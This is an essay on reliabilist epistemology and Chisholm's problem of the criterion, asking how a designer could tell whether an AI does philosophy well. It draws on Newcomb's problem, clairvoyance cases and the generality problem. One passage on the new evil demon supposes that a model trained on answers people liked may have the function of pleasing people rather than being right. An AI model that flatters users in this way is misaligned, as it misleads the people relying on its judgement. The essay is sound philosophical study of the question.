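# Reliabilism and the problem of specifying a philosophically competent AI

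## The problem of the criterion and the designer of a philosophical AI

The problem of the criterion is a puzzle in epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief. To tell which beliefs or methods are good, we seem to need a standard, but to justify a standard, we seem to need examples we already know to be good. Sextus Empiricus described the problem in antiquity, in a handbook of Greek scepticism, and philosophers have returned to it intermittently since. It is now also a practical problem for some people who work on artificial intelligence, who want systems that do philosophy well and need a way to tell whether they have built one. Reliabilists, who hold that a belief is justified if the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs, seem to have an answer, which is that a reasoner can be competent without first having a justified standard. How much this helps a builder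 depends on what exactly solving the problem requires.

### Chisholm's two questions

Present-day discussion of the puzzle owes most to the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm, who in *The Problem of the Criterion* (1982) reduced it to two questions: (A) what do we know, and (B) how are we to decide, in any particular case, whether we know? If we already had an answer to A, we could answer B by working out what the known cases have in common. We could also go the other way, applying an answer to B to particular cases to find out what we know. But without an answer to either question, we have no obvious place to start.

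Chisholm explains the difficulty with an example he takes from Descartes, of a person sorting good apples from bad. Apples are easy to sort because we already know how a good one looks, feels and tastes. With beliefs, that prior knowledge is what we are trying to find. Chisholm accepts that we have good methods for sorting beliefs, such as careful observation, logic and the theory of probability. But presumably we know these methods are good because they have produced good beliefs, and to know that, we must have recognised the good beliefs some other way. The sceptic then asks why we needed the methods at all.

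The problem also arises beyond our knowledge of everyday objects like tables and trees. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Criterion* gives a more general pair of questions (which propositions are true, and how can we tell?) and mentions a moral version from Michael DePaul, who asks which actions are right and what the criteria of right action are. The same circle threatens any subject in which people dispute both the results and the methods for reaching them, and philosophy is one of the clearest examples.

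Chisholm saw three possible responses, though other philosophers have since counted more. A "methodist", in his special sense, starts with an answer to B. David Hume did this when he assumed that beliefs about matters of fact must derive from sense experience, and proposed burning the books that failed this test. Chisholm objects that such a rule is sweeping and arbitrary, and that it is odd for a cautious empiricist to start with one. He adds that if we applied it strictly, we would be left with little beyond our present sensations, and would have to give up our beliefs about trees and houses as well as metaphysics.

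A "particularist" starts with an answer to A. The English philosopher G. E. Moore, with whom Chisholm sides, held up a hand and insisted that he knew it was a hand, and that any theory implying otherwise should be rejected. A particularist can then draw a rule from cases like this, for instance that it is reasonable to trust the senses unless something about the occasion, such as a drug, gives reason for doubt.

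The sceptic refuses both starting points. If you claim to know what you had for breakfast, the sceptic will reply that you cannot count the memory as knowledge until you have checked that your memory is reliable, and that you cannot check this without already knowing what you had for breakfast on some occasions.

None of the three positions has a neutral argument against the others, and Chisholm admits as much: "we can deal with the problem only by begging the question." The sceptic also begs the question, by assuming that neither question has an answer independent of the other. Chisholm's only further argument for particularism is that we do know many things. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this restates the particularist's assumption without defending it. Chisholm later wrote that the problem has no solution, and defended particularism on the more modest ground that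 it lets epistemologists make some progress.

Much of particularism's appeal probably comes from Moore's example, since hardly anyone seriously doubts that he had a hand. A particularist about philosophy would need philosophical conclusions equally hard to doubt, and these are scarce in the very areas where we would want a machine's help.

### Two reasoners and two boxes

Suppose a designer must choose between two AI reasoners. Both produce fluent and careful arguments, but they disagree about Newcomb's problem, a puzzle that Robert Nozick published in 1969. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) gives the usual sums of money. A transparent box holds a thousand dollars, and an opaque box holds either a million dollars or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone or take both. A highly accurate predictor has already put the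 million in the opaque box if and only if it predicted that you would take that box alone.

Nozick saw two arguments that both look valid, and *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) presents both. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, people who take one box can expect 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000, while people who take both can expect 0.01 × $1,000,000 plus the guaranteed $1,000, or $11,000. By this calculation, taking one box has the higher expected payoff whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05 per cent of the time. The second argument is that the money is already in the opaque box or it isn't. If it is, taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 rather than $1,000,000, and if it isn't, taking both yields $1,000 rather than nothing, so taking both yields $1,000 more in either case.

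Two well-known theories of rational choice disagree in this way. Evidential decision theorists take one box because they judge an act by how good the outcome is likely to be, given that one has performed it. Causal decision theorists take both because they judge an act by what it causes.

Suppose one candidate recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem and the other recommends taking two. A methodist designer could choose between them with a scoring rule, such as that the better reasoner is the one whose advice leaves people richer, but this rule already favors one side of the dispute it is meant to settle. One-boxers do leave richer, but defenders of two-boxing reply that the predictor rewards irrationality and that nobody standing in front of the boxes can change what is in them. A rule that rewarded candidates for never passing up a sure extra thousand dollars would favor two-boxing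 instead.

Particularism works no better for the designer. It requires a set of correct answers to start from, and philosophers dispute the correct answer to Newcomb's problem. Everyone agrees about plenty of ordinary decisions, but the two candidate systems may agree about them too, in which case those decisions give no ground for preferring either system. A philosopher can accept scepticism and suspend judgement, but a designer who does so still has to choose whether to release one system, the other, or neither.

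The disagreement in this story is imaginary, at least for recent systems. *Every major LLM is a 1 box smoking thirder* reports that seven leading models of early 2026, among them Claude Opus 4.5, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3, all favoured taking one box. But these models are trained on much of the same text, so their agreement may reflect their training data more than the truth. A designer would need a reason to think otherwise before relying on it.

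Whole philosophical traditions also disagree about what counts as good philosophy. In the comments on *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?*, a 2024 essay by the computer engineer Wei Dai, one reader imagines an AI trained to write in the style of the French philosopher Jacques Derrida. The commenter says that readers from the analytic tradition, which prizes explicit argument, would call the output bad philosophy, while a committed phenomenologist would call the analytic alternative so bad that it isn't even philosophy. Dai concedes that this is a hard part of the problem and offers only a partial plan, which is to work out what each tradition is doing when it does philosophy and then decide what to do next.

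### Checkable questions and open ones

The designer faces a harder problem with open philosophical questions than with checkable ones. A question is checkable if people can confirm its answer by proof, measurement, outcome or another accepted procedure. Whether 8,191 is prime is checkable. So is which option evidential decision theory recommends in Newcomb's problem once the probabilities are fixed, because the answer follows from the theory's definition by arithmetic. A philosophical question is open if informed people disagree about it and there is no accepted procedure for checking the answer. Examples include whether one really ought to take only the opaque box and whether insects have a claim on our moral concern.

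Mathematical and philosophical questions differ in whether people agree on what would settle them, not in how difficult they are. A conjecture can go unproved for a century even though mathematicians agree on what would settle it. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), Dai writes that a proof can end any debate in mathematics, perhaps after a few rounds of finding and fixing flaws, whereas there may be no fixed number of rounds that would settle every debate in philosophy. An open question may still have a right answer, even if nobody can yet demonstrate it to those who disagree.

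The two kinds of question can be closely related. The research group Epoch AI describes DTBench, a Redwood Research team's test of 537 multiple-choice questions on problems like Newcomb's. The Redwood team treats 407 as "capability" questions with objectively correct answers. The other 130 probe a model's attitudes, such as whether it recommends taking one box.

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) prints samples with the same labels. One attitude question is whether to cooperate when two exact copies of an agent play the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. A capability question is about Alice, who might want to buy a sleep mask before facing a version of Newcomb's problem in which she can see into the boxes. The two questions share a subject and vocabulary, but only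 the one about Alice has an answer key. Deciding which label a question gets also takes some judgement. Another sample describes a gene that causes both heart attacks and late rising, and the question is whether rising late causes heart attacks. It is labelled "attitude", though many readers would think the description settles the matter.

A designer can mark a model's answers to the capability questions without taking a philosophical side, but marks on the attitude questions would mostly reflect the designer's own views. Good marks on capability may or may not be evidence of good judgement on the rest, though a designer who cannot mark the open questions directly has every reason to hope that they are.

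### Internalism and externalism

Chisholm's puzzle is compelling partly because it seems that a competent thinker should be able to state and defend the standard. Epistemologists disagree about whether justification requires this. Internalists hold that what makes a belief justified must be accessible to the believer or part of the believer's mental life. It follows, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification* explains, that if two thinkers are exactly alike internally, the same beliefs are justified for both. Externalists deny this and hold that a belief can be justified by something the believer is neither aware of nor able to discover by reflection, such as how the belief came about.

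The stock illustration is the chicken-sexer, who sorts male chicks from female ones reliably with no idea how. Take a sorter who has never learned of their own success rate. An internalist will ask what reason this person has for thinking that the chick in hand is male, and there seems to be none. An externalist can reply that the belief is justified anyway, because of the dependable connection between the sorter's verdicts and the chicks. (Some philosophers prefer to say that the sorter knows without being justified.)

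Internalists object that a standard nobody can consult is no use to a person who wonders what to believe. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in Epistemology* records David Armstrong's early reply that a perfectly good definition of an albino may be useless for finding albinos. Similarly, what makes a belief justified is a separate question from how anyone finds out that it is. This reply is fair if all we want is a definition, but the designer needs a way to identify justified beliefs.

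### White boxes and black boxes

Dai had described the designer's options a decade before the essay about hands, in *Three Approaches to “Friendliness”* (2013). Dai worried that a very powerful AI would need answers to open questions in ethics, decision theory, the philosophy of mind and much else, and could do lasting damage by acting on wrong answers. Its builders might try to solve all the philosophical problems beforehand and code in the solutions, which Dai calls normative AI. But philosophers have made slow progress for centuries, and the builders would also have to foresee every problem the AI might meet.

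The alternative is to build a machine that can do philosophy for itself. The builders of a white-box philosophical AI understand what doing philosophy consists of well enough to write it down as an algorithm, while the builders of a black-box philosophical AI use the ability of human philosophers without understanding it. In Chisholm's terms, the builder of a normative AI needs an answer to question A, a stock of correct conclusions, and the builder of a white-box AI needs an answer to question B.

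Dai thought the white box was perhaps the most promising of the three approaches, for the rather weak reason that few people had tried it and so nobody had shown it to be superhumanly hard. The black box seemed risky to him because it is hard to test or debug something you do not understand. Some black box designs also seemed to need a superhumanly powerful AI before the borrowed philosophers could start work, which would leave no safe way to test the design.

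By 2019 Dai was considering a black box closer to current practice, a model that learns from the observable record of human philosophising. *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* divides what philosophers do into proposing ideas and arguments, evaluating them, and changing, in response to past arguments, a hidden state that governs how they propose and evaluate next time. Machine learning might capture the evaluating, but Dai doubts that it can capture the proposing, for which there is little training data, or the hidden state, which nobody can observe. Without understanding the original process, we also have no good way to know that the copy won't reach different answers. In a 2026 interview, Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy*, Dai discusses whether people must solve "metaphilosophy", the question of what philosophy is and how it works, before they can trust AIs on crucial questions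 about the long-run future.

Still, the black box might greatly attract a builder, and lead them to the externalists, because it requires no agreed standard of good philosophy and no list of correct answers. Human philosophers have never agreed on how good philosophy works, yet some of them seem to do it well. Perhaps, like chicken-sexers, they are reliable without being able to explain how. If competence is a matter of being reliable, and being reliable doesn't require an explanation, then a machine could acquire their competence without one. It would be enough for the humans to be reliable and for the machine to keep whatever made them so.

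## How reliabilism avoids the circle

The philosopher Alvin Goldman, in *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979), gave reliabilism the form that most later writers defend or attack. He wanted to explain when a belief is justified without using "justified" or related terms such as "knows" or "has good grounds". He compares this to utilitarianism, which explains when an act is right by how much happiness it produces, without using other moral terms. The restriction matters for the problem of the criterion. If we explained justified beliefs as those we hold on good grounds, we would need a way to tell good grounds from bad, which would return us to Chisholm's two questions. Goldman instead appeals to whether the process that produced a belief usually produces true ones, which is a fact about the world, like whether a clock keeps good time.

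### Justification as reliability

Some beliefs seem unjustified even though they could not possibly be false. In one of Goldman's examples, Nelson believes a complicated mathematical truth only because of thoroughly confused reasoning. The problem is how he formed the belief, so a theory of justification has to take the causes of beliefs into account. The causes that seem bad, such as wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation, produce many false beliefs, while those that seem good, such as perception, memory and sound reasoning, mostly produce true ones. Goldman concludes that a belief's justification depends on the reliability of its cause, meaning the cause's tendency to produce true beliefs.

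He leaves this vague in two places, because he thinks our everyday notion is vague there too. He doesn't say how high the share of truths must be, only that it can be less than 100 per cent, which means that a justified belief can be false. And a "tendency" might be how often the process actually yields truths in the long run, or how often it would do so in other realistic circumstances. What has the tendency is a process type, a general kind of belief-forming process such as recognising things by sight. A single act of looking can be right or wrong, but it can't be right 80 per cent of the time. (How broadly to draw these types is a notorious difficulty in its own right.)

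The definition doesn't quite work for reasoning, since a perfectly good inference from false premises may well end in a false conclusion. Memory has the same problem: an excellent memory preserves a mistake as faithfully as a truth. So Goldman calls a process that works on existing beliefs "conditionally reliable" if enough of its output beliefs are true when its input beliefs are true. His theory then has two main clauses:

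- If a belief comes directly from a process that takes no beliefs as inputs, and that process is reliable, the belief is justified.
- If a belief comes directly from a process that does take beliefs as inputs, that process is at least conditionally reliable, and the input beliefs are themselves justified, then the new belief is justified too.

A closing clause adds that no other beliefs are justified. Suppose you see that the street is wet and infer that it has rained. The inference is conditionally reliable, and it starts from a belief that came from sight, which needs no earlier belief, so the chain ends there. Every justified belief has an ancestry of this kind. Two people in the same state of mind today can therefore differ in what they are justified in believing, if they got there by different routes. A person can also be justified without knowing it. Someone who has long forgotten the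 compelling evidence they once had for a belief may be unable to defend it, but Goldman still counts the belief as justified.

Most philosophy is reasoning, so the second clause governs most of it. A machine could draw every inference flawlessly and still have few justified philosophical beliefs, because flawless inference is only conditionally reliable and the premises must be justified too. Much of the dispute over Newcomb's problem, for instance, is about which principle of choice to start from. If a philosopher or a machine accepts such a principle because it seems right, the belief is justified only if things that seem right in this way are usually true. Goldman treats the intuition of a simple logical truth as a psychological process like any other, but too fast for us to observe. Intuitions about decision theory may be processes too, but it is much harder to say whether they are reliable.

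Goldman mentions in a note the further problem that every step in a long argument can be reliable while the whole argument is not. If each of ten steps independently has a 95 per cent chance of being sound, the chance that all ten are sound is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60 per cent. Under Goldman's clauses, the conclusion can still count as justified. He replies that he is describing the everyday notion of justification, which people formed without noticing this problem, and that anyone who wants a stricter notion could strengthen the clauses. A designer who hopes to rely on a machine's long arguments would presumably want the stricter notion.

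Goldman also has to deal with defeaters, pieces of information that remove the justification a belief would otherwise have. Suppose Jones has accurate memories of being seven. His parents, whom he has excellent reason to trust, tell him falsely that he had amnesia at that age and that his memories of it are inventions. Jones goes on believing what he remembers. His memory is reliable, so the two clauses count his beliefs as justified, but the beliefs don't seem justified.

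One remedy would be to require that the believer also be justified in thinking the process reliable. Goldman rejects it because it would put the word "justified" back into the explanation. He also rejects two weaker requirements. The first is that the believer think the process reliable, which Jones could satisfy by stubbornly trusting his memory. The second is that this belief itself come from a reliable process, which would mean that animals and young children, who have no views about where their beliefs come from, have no justified beliefs. Goldman instead proposes that a belief from a reliable process is justified unless the believer had another reliable or conditionally reliable process available that would have led them to give up the belief if they had used it as well. Jones had such a process, because he could have weighed what his parents told him. Goldman uses "available" mainly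 for recalling evidence one already has and working out what follows from it, and he doesn't require anyone to look for more.

### The escape in four steps

Because Goldman doesn't require a believer to have any view about reliability, a reliabilist can try to escape Chisholm's circle as follows:

1. The circle depends on the principle that a source can justify you in believing something only if you are first justified in thinking that the source is reliable.
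2. Reliabilists reject this principle.
3. So a reasoner with a reliable method can have justified philosophical beliefs without having a criterion of good philosophy.
4. So people can build a competent philosophical machine without having such a criterion.

Chisholm's sceptic relied on the principle in step 1 to demand that you check your memory before trusting it about breakfast. A reliabilist can answer that if your memory is in fact reliable and you have no defeater, you are already justified in trusting it, even if you never check it.

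Step 3 doesn't follow from step 2 alone, because rejecting the requirement that you first be justified in trusting a source leaves open what makes a belief justified. The argument also needs Goldman's claim that reliability is enough for justification when there is no defeater. Even with that claim, step 3 doesn't show that an unreliable method produces justified beliefs, however good the method seems to the reasoner using it.

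Step 4 needs separate examination because it concerns the people who build the reasoner, not the reasoner itself. A chicken-sexer may not need to know that their method works, but a farmer hiring chicken-sexers may still need to find out whose method works. Talvinen (2009) raises a more general worry of this kind in *The Inevitability of Skepticism*, granting that we may well know most of what we think we know but arguing that we have no way to tell whether we do.

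### Whether externalism is the only way out

The philosopher James Van Cleve argued in 2003 that only externalists can avoid scepticism. Bergmann discusses this argument and similar ones in *Externalist Responses to Skepticism*. Roughly, if a source can give you knowledge only after you know that the source is reliable, you would need some knowledge before you could get any, so knowledge is impossible. If a source can instead give you knowledge before you know anything about its reliability, knowledge is easy to get, and whether you have it depends on facts about the source that you may know nothing about, which is what externalists say. Van Cleve accepts that this second option has a drawback, because it permits epistemic circularity, which is relying on a source of belief while arguing that the same source is reliable.

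Bergmann is an externalist but thinks the argument overreaches, because it attributes to internalists a demand that many of them don't make. He calls the version of internalism that does lead to scepticism Strong Awareness Internalism. On this view, your belief is justified only if you are aware of something that supports it and also judge that thing to be relevant to whether you should hold the belief, or at least conceive of it as relevant. But the judgement would itself have to be justified, which would take a further, more complicated judgement, and so on without end, and nobody can make all of these judgements. A more moderate internalist can say that your belief that there is a tree outside is justified because it fits your visual experience, even if you have no opinion about whether it fits.

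Steup (2019) says in *Easy Knowledge, Circularity, and the Puzzle of Reliability Knowledge* that "dogmatic foundationalists" agree with reliabilists that an experience can give you knowledge before you are in a position to know that it is reliable. Steup rejects both views but is not a sceptic. He thinks that knowing things by perception and knowing that perception is reliable depend on each other, and that this is harmless because neither has to come first.

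Philosophers who aren't reliabilists can also escape the circle, since they too can reject the principle that the circle depends on. But this gives them little reassurance. Bergmann points out that a demon could make a belief seem to fit your experience when it doesn't. A moderate internalist who is asked how they know this isn't happening has to reply, like the externalist, that they don't need to know. Both also have to admit that a crystal-ball gazer could give the same reply. If the gazer's beliefs are consistent and nothing else the gazer knows contradicts them, Bergmann thinks there may be no philosophical argument that would change the gazer's mind. He is content to say that perception is reliable and crystal balls aren't. That seems reasonable for crystal balls, since hardly anyone is in doubt about them, but we are much less sure which of the rival schools of philosophy is unreliable.

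### Norman and Truetemp

The best-known objections to step 3 are stories about people who are reliable but have no idea that they are. *Reliabilism and its Rivals* (Beddor 2026) surveys these objections and the replies to them. In Laurence BonJour's 1980 example, Norman is a perfectly reliable clairvoyant with no evidence for or against his having the power. One day he has a hunch that the president is in New York, and believes it. The belief comes from a reliable process, but BonJour calls it "epistemically irrational and irresponsible". If Norman believes he is clairvoyant, he has no reason to. If he doesn't believe it, then as far as he can tell he has no way of knowing where the president is, and he ought to drop the idea as a baseless hunch.

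Keith Lehrer's Truetemp has routine brain surgery. Without telling him, the surgeon implants a device that reads the outside temperature with great accuracy and turns each reading into a thought. Truetemp finds himself thinking that it is exactly 74.5 degrees outside, and believes it without checking. Other people can't judge temperature nearly so precisely, and he has no reason to think he is any better at it.

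Norman's case is easy to adapt to an AI. Suppose an AI concludes that one should take only the opaque box in Newcomb's problem. Suppose also that this verdict and nearly all of its other philosophical verdicts are correct, but that it has no view about whether or why it is reliable. If BonJour is right about Norman, the AI's beliefs (if it has any) are unjustified, and step 3 is false.

Some reliabilists try to explain the intuition about Norman without changing much else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) describes the "approved-list" view, on which ordinary people keep mental lists of processes they have found reliable or unreliable and judge new cases by their resemblance to those processes. Norman's hunches resemble extrasensory perception, which most people distrust, so we call his belief unjustified even though his power works in the story.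 This is plausible as psychology, but it makes the verdict on a philosophical machine depend on whether people group it with careful scholars or with fortune-tellers, while a builder wants to know whether the machine gets things right.

Jack Lyons proposes an extra condition instead. A belief that doesn't rest on inference must come from what he calls a primal system, which develops through a mixture of learning and innate constraints and whose workings the believer can't observe by introspection. Truetemp's implant fails this condition, and so does Norman's clairvoyance if it came from a recent accident. Lyons contrasts Norman with Nyrmoon, an alien whose whole species evolved clairvoyance and whose clairvoyant beliefs seem justified. Beddor answers with Nyrmoon's cousin Noramoon, who was born without the power but got a better version of it from radioactive waste an hour later. Beddor is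 inclined to think her beliefs are as good as Nyrmoon's. A trained neural network might well pass Lyons's test, since it learns within limits that its architecture sets. An equally reliable component that engineers added the day before release would fail, but it is hard to see why that difference should matter to anyone choosing between the two.

Goldman's own reply, from 1986, seems to be the best of them. He doubts that Norman lacks evidence. If Norman had been clairvoyant all along, he would have noticed beliefs popping into his head and later turning out to be true. He hasn't, which is evidence that he lacks the power and so a defeater for his belief. Beddor tests this with Baby Norman, who lies in his crib and forms the clairvoyant belief that his father is in the kitchen. The baby has had no time to collect evidence against his power, and Beddor thinks his belief is justified, or at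 least much closer to being justified than the adult's. Some philosophers still feel that something is wrong with the baby's belief. But if Beddor is right, Baby Norman is an example of the kind of reasoner described in step 3, one who is justified by reliability alone.

Unlike the baby, however, a machine that learned from human writing has evidence that philosophical verdicts that simply seem right are often wrong, because its training data contain centuries of confident philosophers contradicting one another. But half of Goldman's case against Norman doesn't apply to the machine. Norman's hunches are easy to check, so his lack of confirmed ones counts against him. Nobody can check verdicts on open philosophical questions, so a machine would have no confirmed ones even if every verdict were true, and their absence is only weak evidence that it is unreliable. The poor record of others who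 were equally confident still probably puts the machine closer to the adult Norman than to the baby, unless it has contrary evidence, such as its own success on other questions.

Truetemp's surgeon is in a better position than he is to judge the implant, because she could compare it with other thermometers. If she told him the results, he would have good reason to trust his strange new thoughts. The builder of a philosophical machine has no comparable independent way to check its answers.

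### The new evil demon

Stewart Cohen's "new evil demon" problem, from 1984, challenges reliabilism's claim that a justified belief must be reliably formed. In Beddor's version, Renée's life seems ordinary to her, but all her perceptions are illusions arranged by a demon. Her perception is therefore unreliable, yet when she seems to see a tree, most people feel that she is justified in believing that there is one in front of her.

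The four-step escape needs only the claim that reliability is enough for justification, so Renée's case doesn't refute it directly, but it does weaken the theory behind it. If her experiences justify her beliefs, then perhaps ours justify our beliefs too, whether or not our senses are reliable.

Some reliabilists deny that Renée is justified and look for something else to say in her favour. Timothy Williamson calls her blameless. She is like a driver who does 61 miles an hour in a 60 zone because the speedometer has just broken and shows 59. The driver breaks the rule but has a good excuse. Beddor objects that Renée seems to believe as she should, since it would be odd to advise her to believe that there is no tree or to suspend judgement. Lyons gives her credit for conditional reliability, because she draws sensible conclusions from what she believes. But this credit doesn't extend to her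 basic perceptual beliefs, and it is too easy to earn. Beddor imagines a man called Ken who believes that the moon is made of cheese and that techno is the highest form of art. Ken earns the same credit when he infers that both are true.

Other reliabilists accept that Renée is justified and change the circumstances in which they measure reliability. They may measure it in our world, where perception is reliable, instead of hers. But Beddor points out that a demon in Renée's world could then say, just as truly, that our perceptual beliefs are unjustified. Or they may measure it in the conditions in which a process performs its function. Vision exists because it helped our ancestors represent their surroundings accurately, so that is its function, and it performs it in normal conditions. This makes Renée justified if she was moved to the demon's world from one like ours. But if her ancestors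 always lived under the demon, their vision never represented their surroundings accurately, so hers doesn't have that function. A similar problem could arise for machines. If a developer trained a model by rewarding answers that people liked, its function may be to please people, and it could do that perfectly without being right about philosophy.

A machine like Renée might have learned everything from a civilisation whose moral intuitions were badly mistaken. It reasons as carefully as a twin that learned from a wiser civilisation, and uses what it learned equally well. Many people would say that the two machines are equally justified, but anyone who acted on the first machine's advice would be acting on false moral beliefs. Even an internalist who thinks that Renée is fully justified would want to avoid building a machine like her, so reliability matters to the builder whether or not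 justification consists in it.

### Adding evidence to reliability

If Norman's trouble is that he has a defeater, reliabilists need an account of defeaters, and Goldman's has problems. Beddor describes Dina, who sees a red sculpture in a gallery. Steph, who works there, tells her that the sculpture is really white and that hidden lamps make it look red. Dina now has a defeater, and Goldman's clause explains this well, because she could have believed Steph and would then have stopped believing that the sculpture is red. Then the curator, Cora, tells her that Steph is thinking of a different exhibit. Dina's original belief seems justified again, but believing Steph is still a generally reliable process that she could use, so Goldman's clause still counts her belief as defeated.

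In Beddor's other counterexample, Harry sees a tree in good light. He is also very good at predicting what the philosopher Peter Unger, who was a sceptic in 1975, would advise about any belief, and he would follow that advice if he thought about it. Goldman's clause implies that Harry isn't justified in believing in the tree, because he has a reliable process available that would make him suspend judgement about it. This seems absurd. The example fits language models fairly well, since they can predict what a sceptic would advise on almost any topic. If a model were also disposed to follow that advice, Goldman's clause would leave it with hardly any justified beliefs, however good its methods were.

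Several philosophers have therefore tried combining reliabilism with evidentialism, the view that a belief is justified if the believer's evidence supports it. Juan Comesaña requires that a justified belief come from a reliable process and also be based on evidence that the believer has. He says Norman has none. Beddor asks why the hunch itself isn't evidence, if it comes with a distinctive image or a ringing in the ears that only real clairvoyants experience. One might answer that such an experience isn't evidence about the president, but then we need to know what makes one thing evidence for another. High objective probability isn't enough, because a trainee doctor may see symptoms that only one disease can cause, and the symptoms don't support that diagnosis for the trainee until he or she learns of the connection. Comesaña now relies on a notion of evidential probability that he doesn't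 explain in terms of reliability, which brings back the kind of term Goldman wanted to avoid.

Beddor thinks that reliabilists can do better by explaining evidence in terms of reliability. On this proposal, called Reasons Reliabilism, you have an initial reason to believe something if a reliable process available to you would produce that belief from a state you are in, such as a visual experience. Conditionally reliable processes extend these reasons from one belief to another. A defeater is just a further reason, either to think that the belief is false or to think that your original reason doesn't indicate the truth.

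Beddor borrows a procedure from the philosopher John Pollock to work out which reasons are ultimately undefeated. At level 0, every reason counts. At each later level, a reason counts unless it is defeated by a reason that counted at the level before. At level 1, Dina's visual experience stops counting because of Steph's testimony, and Steph's testimony stops counting because of Cora's. At level 2, the visual experience counts again, because Steph's testimony did not count at level 1. It continues to count at every later level, so Dina is justified. Harry is also justified, because a prediction of Unger's advice is not a reason to think that the tree isn't there or that Harry's eyes are misleading him.

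Beddor also extends reliabilism to degrees of belief. If a claim is true, a confidence of 0.7 in it is more accurate than a confidence of 0.2. On this version, your initial degrees of belief must come from a process that tends to make them accurate, and so must your way of revising them. R. A. Briggs and Richard Pettigrew have proved that for any plan that departs from the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, some plan that follows the rule is more accurate however the world turns out. So a person who ignores evidence, as Norman does, is using a less reliable method than they could. (The proof adds accuracy before the revision to accuracy after it. If only the final accuracy counts, the guarantee disappears.) But following the rule doesn't always correct inaccurate initial beliefs. Someone who starts out certain that invaders from space are among us will stay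 certain whatever evidence comes in, as long as it is consistent with that belief. On open philosophical questions, a great deal depends on how plausible the rival principles seem at the start, and nobody has a set of known answers to check those first impressions against.

Beddor is cautiously optimistic about the overall case for reliabilism, which seems about right. The newer theories also give a more definite verdict on the machine that answers correctly with no view about why. On Reasons Reliabilism, the machine has an initial reason for its answer to Newcomb's problem, because the answer comes from states that reliably lead it to the truth. It also has a defeater if the long record of confident philosophers contradicting one another is reason enough to think that such states don't indicate the truth. Dina got her justification back because Cora knew the exhibition. The machine would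 similarly need someone or something that could give it good reason to think that it differs from all those philosophers.

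## Which process, and reliable over which questions

Reliabilists hold that a belief's justification depends on how reliable the type of process that produced it is. But every act of looking or reasoning belongs to many types, some far more reliable than others. In *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, Conee and Feldman (1998) argue that reliabilists have no principled way to say which type counts, and that until they find one, their theory doesn't tell us whether any particular belief is justified. Designers face the same difficulty when they ask how reliable a philosophical machine is, because the answer depends on which of its outputs they count.

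### One belief, many processes

In Conee and Feldman's example, Smith has good eyesight, knows trees well, and sees a maple through the window on a sunny afternoon. She is plainly justified in believing that there is a maple near the house. Her belief came from vision, which is fairly reliable. It also came from judging a tree by the shape of its leaves, and from identifying the species of a tree behind a solid obstruction (here a pane of glass), which people are generally bad at. All three descriptions of the process are accurate, and we could add more indefinitely.

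Reliabilism explains nothing if we pick whichever process type gives the verdict we already accept. Conee and Feldman compare this to saying that "the suitable type" of horse wins races, then waiting for the results before saying which type was suitable. They want a general rule for choosing types that gives sensible verdicts without relying on another theory of justification. A rule with only two types, belief based on adequate evidence and belief based on inadequate evidence, might give sensible verdicts, but the adequacy of the evidence would determine every verdict.

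Everyday types of process are too broad. You can tell at a glance that there is a tree in the garden, but not how many leaves it has. Very narrow types fail as well. Suppose Jones counts the notches along the edge of a leaf, divides by six, and declares the tree an elm if he gets nine, which he thinks is the magic number for elms. Suppose also that only elm leaves have that many notches. If the type includes only beliefs with exactly the same causes and content as Jones's belief that the tree is an elm, he is as reliable as a botanist. Conee and Feldman call the prospects for a solution "worse than bleak".

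According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Goldman later replied that we routinely judge processes reliable without specifying their type. Geraldine sinks more than 80 per cent of her shots at the gym, and a friend who watches her can tell that her technique is reliable without being able to say what it is. This seems right about Geraldine, but her friend can see whether the ball goes in, and doesn't yet know how well she shoots from the halfway line.

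Suppose a designer asks a model whether an enormous population of people with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller population of very happy people. This is a standard question in population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. The model's answer is no. We could class this answer with all the model's outputs, with its outputs on philosophy, or with its outputs on population ethics, and the model might be right 95 per cent of the time in the first class, 70 per cent in the second and 40 per cent in the third. We could also class it only with the model's replies to this exact question. If those replies are always the same, they are either all right or all wrong, and the designer would need to know the answer already to tell which.

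We also have to decide where the process begins. In *The Temporal Generality Problem*, Weatherson (2012) imagines hearing an astrologer say that Napoleon will win the 2013 US presidential election, believing it, and deducing that there will be an election in 2013. The deduction is flawless, but the whole process, starting with believing the astrologer, is unreliable. Weatherson thinks we can handle this case by describing the last step as deduction from an unreliably formed belief, though he doubts that this works for every case. The same issue arises for a model, which may reason carefully after reading a question but whose process, if we count from training, also includes learning from philosophers who contradicted one another.

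### What an average leaves out

Suppose the designer tests the model on 9,500 checkable questions and 500 open ones and, unrealistically, somebody knows all the answers. The model gets 98 per cent of the checkable questions right (9,310) and 40 per cent of the open ones (200), so it is 95.1 per cent reliable overall. *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023) notes that reliabilism seems to justify us in believing the outputs of many highly accurate algorithms, though some reliabilists recommend caution. Without that caution, we would be justified in believing the model's answers about population ethics, even if most of them are wrong.

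The open questions hardly affect the total. The model would have scored 93.1 per cent with all 500 wrong and 98.1 per cent with all 500 right. The total also depends on the mix of questions. If a share *p* of the questions are open, the model's overall reliability is 0.98 − 0.58*p*. This gives 95.1 per cent for the test, where *p* is 0.05, but only 69 per cent for someone who asks open questions half the time, and 40 per cent for a philosopher who asks only open questions. A real designer would have only the 98 per cent figure for the other questions, because nobody can mark the open ones.

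*Justification-Based Reliability in Machine Learning* (2019) argues that a model's high average accuracy doesn't justify relying on it, because an average doesn't show where the model is unreliable. It proposes classifiers that abstain when their training data provide too little evidence for a prediction. Abstaining is sensible for a camera that detects pedestrians, but a philosophical machine that abstained on every open question would be useless for the work we wanted it to do.

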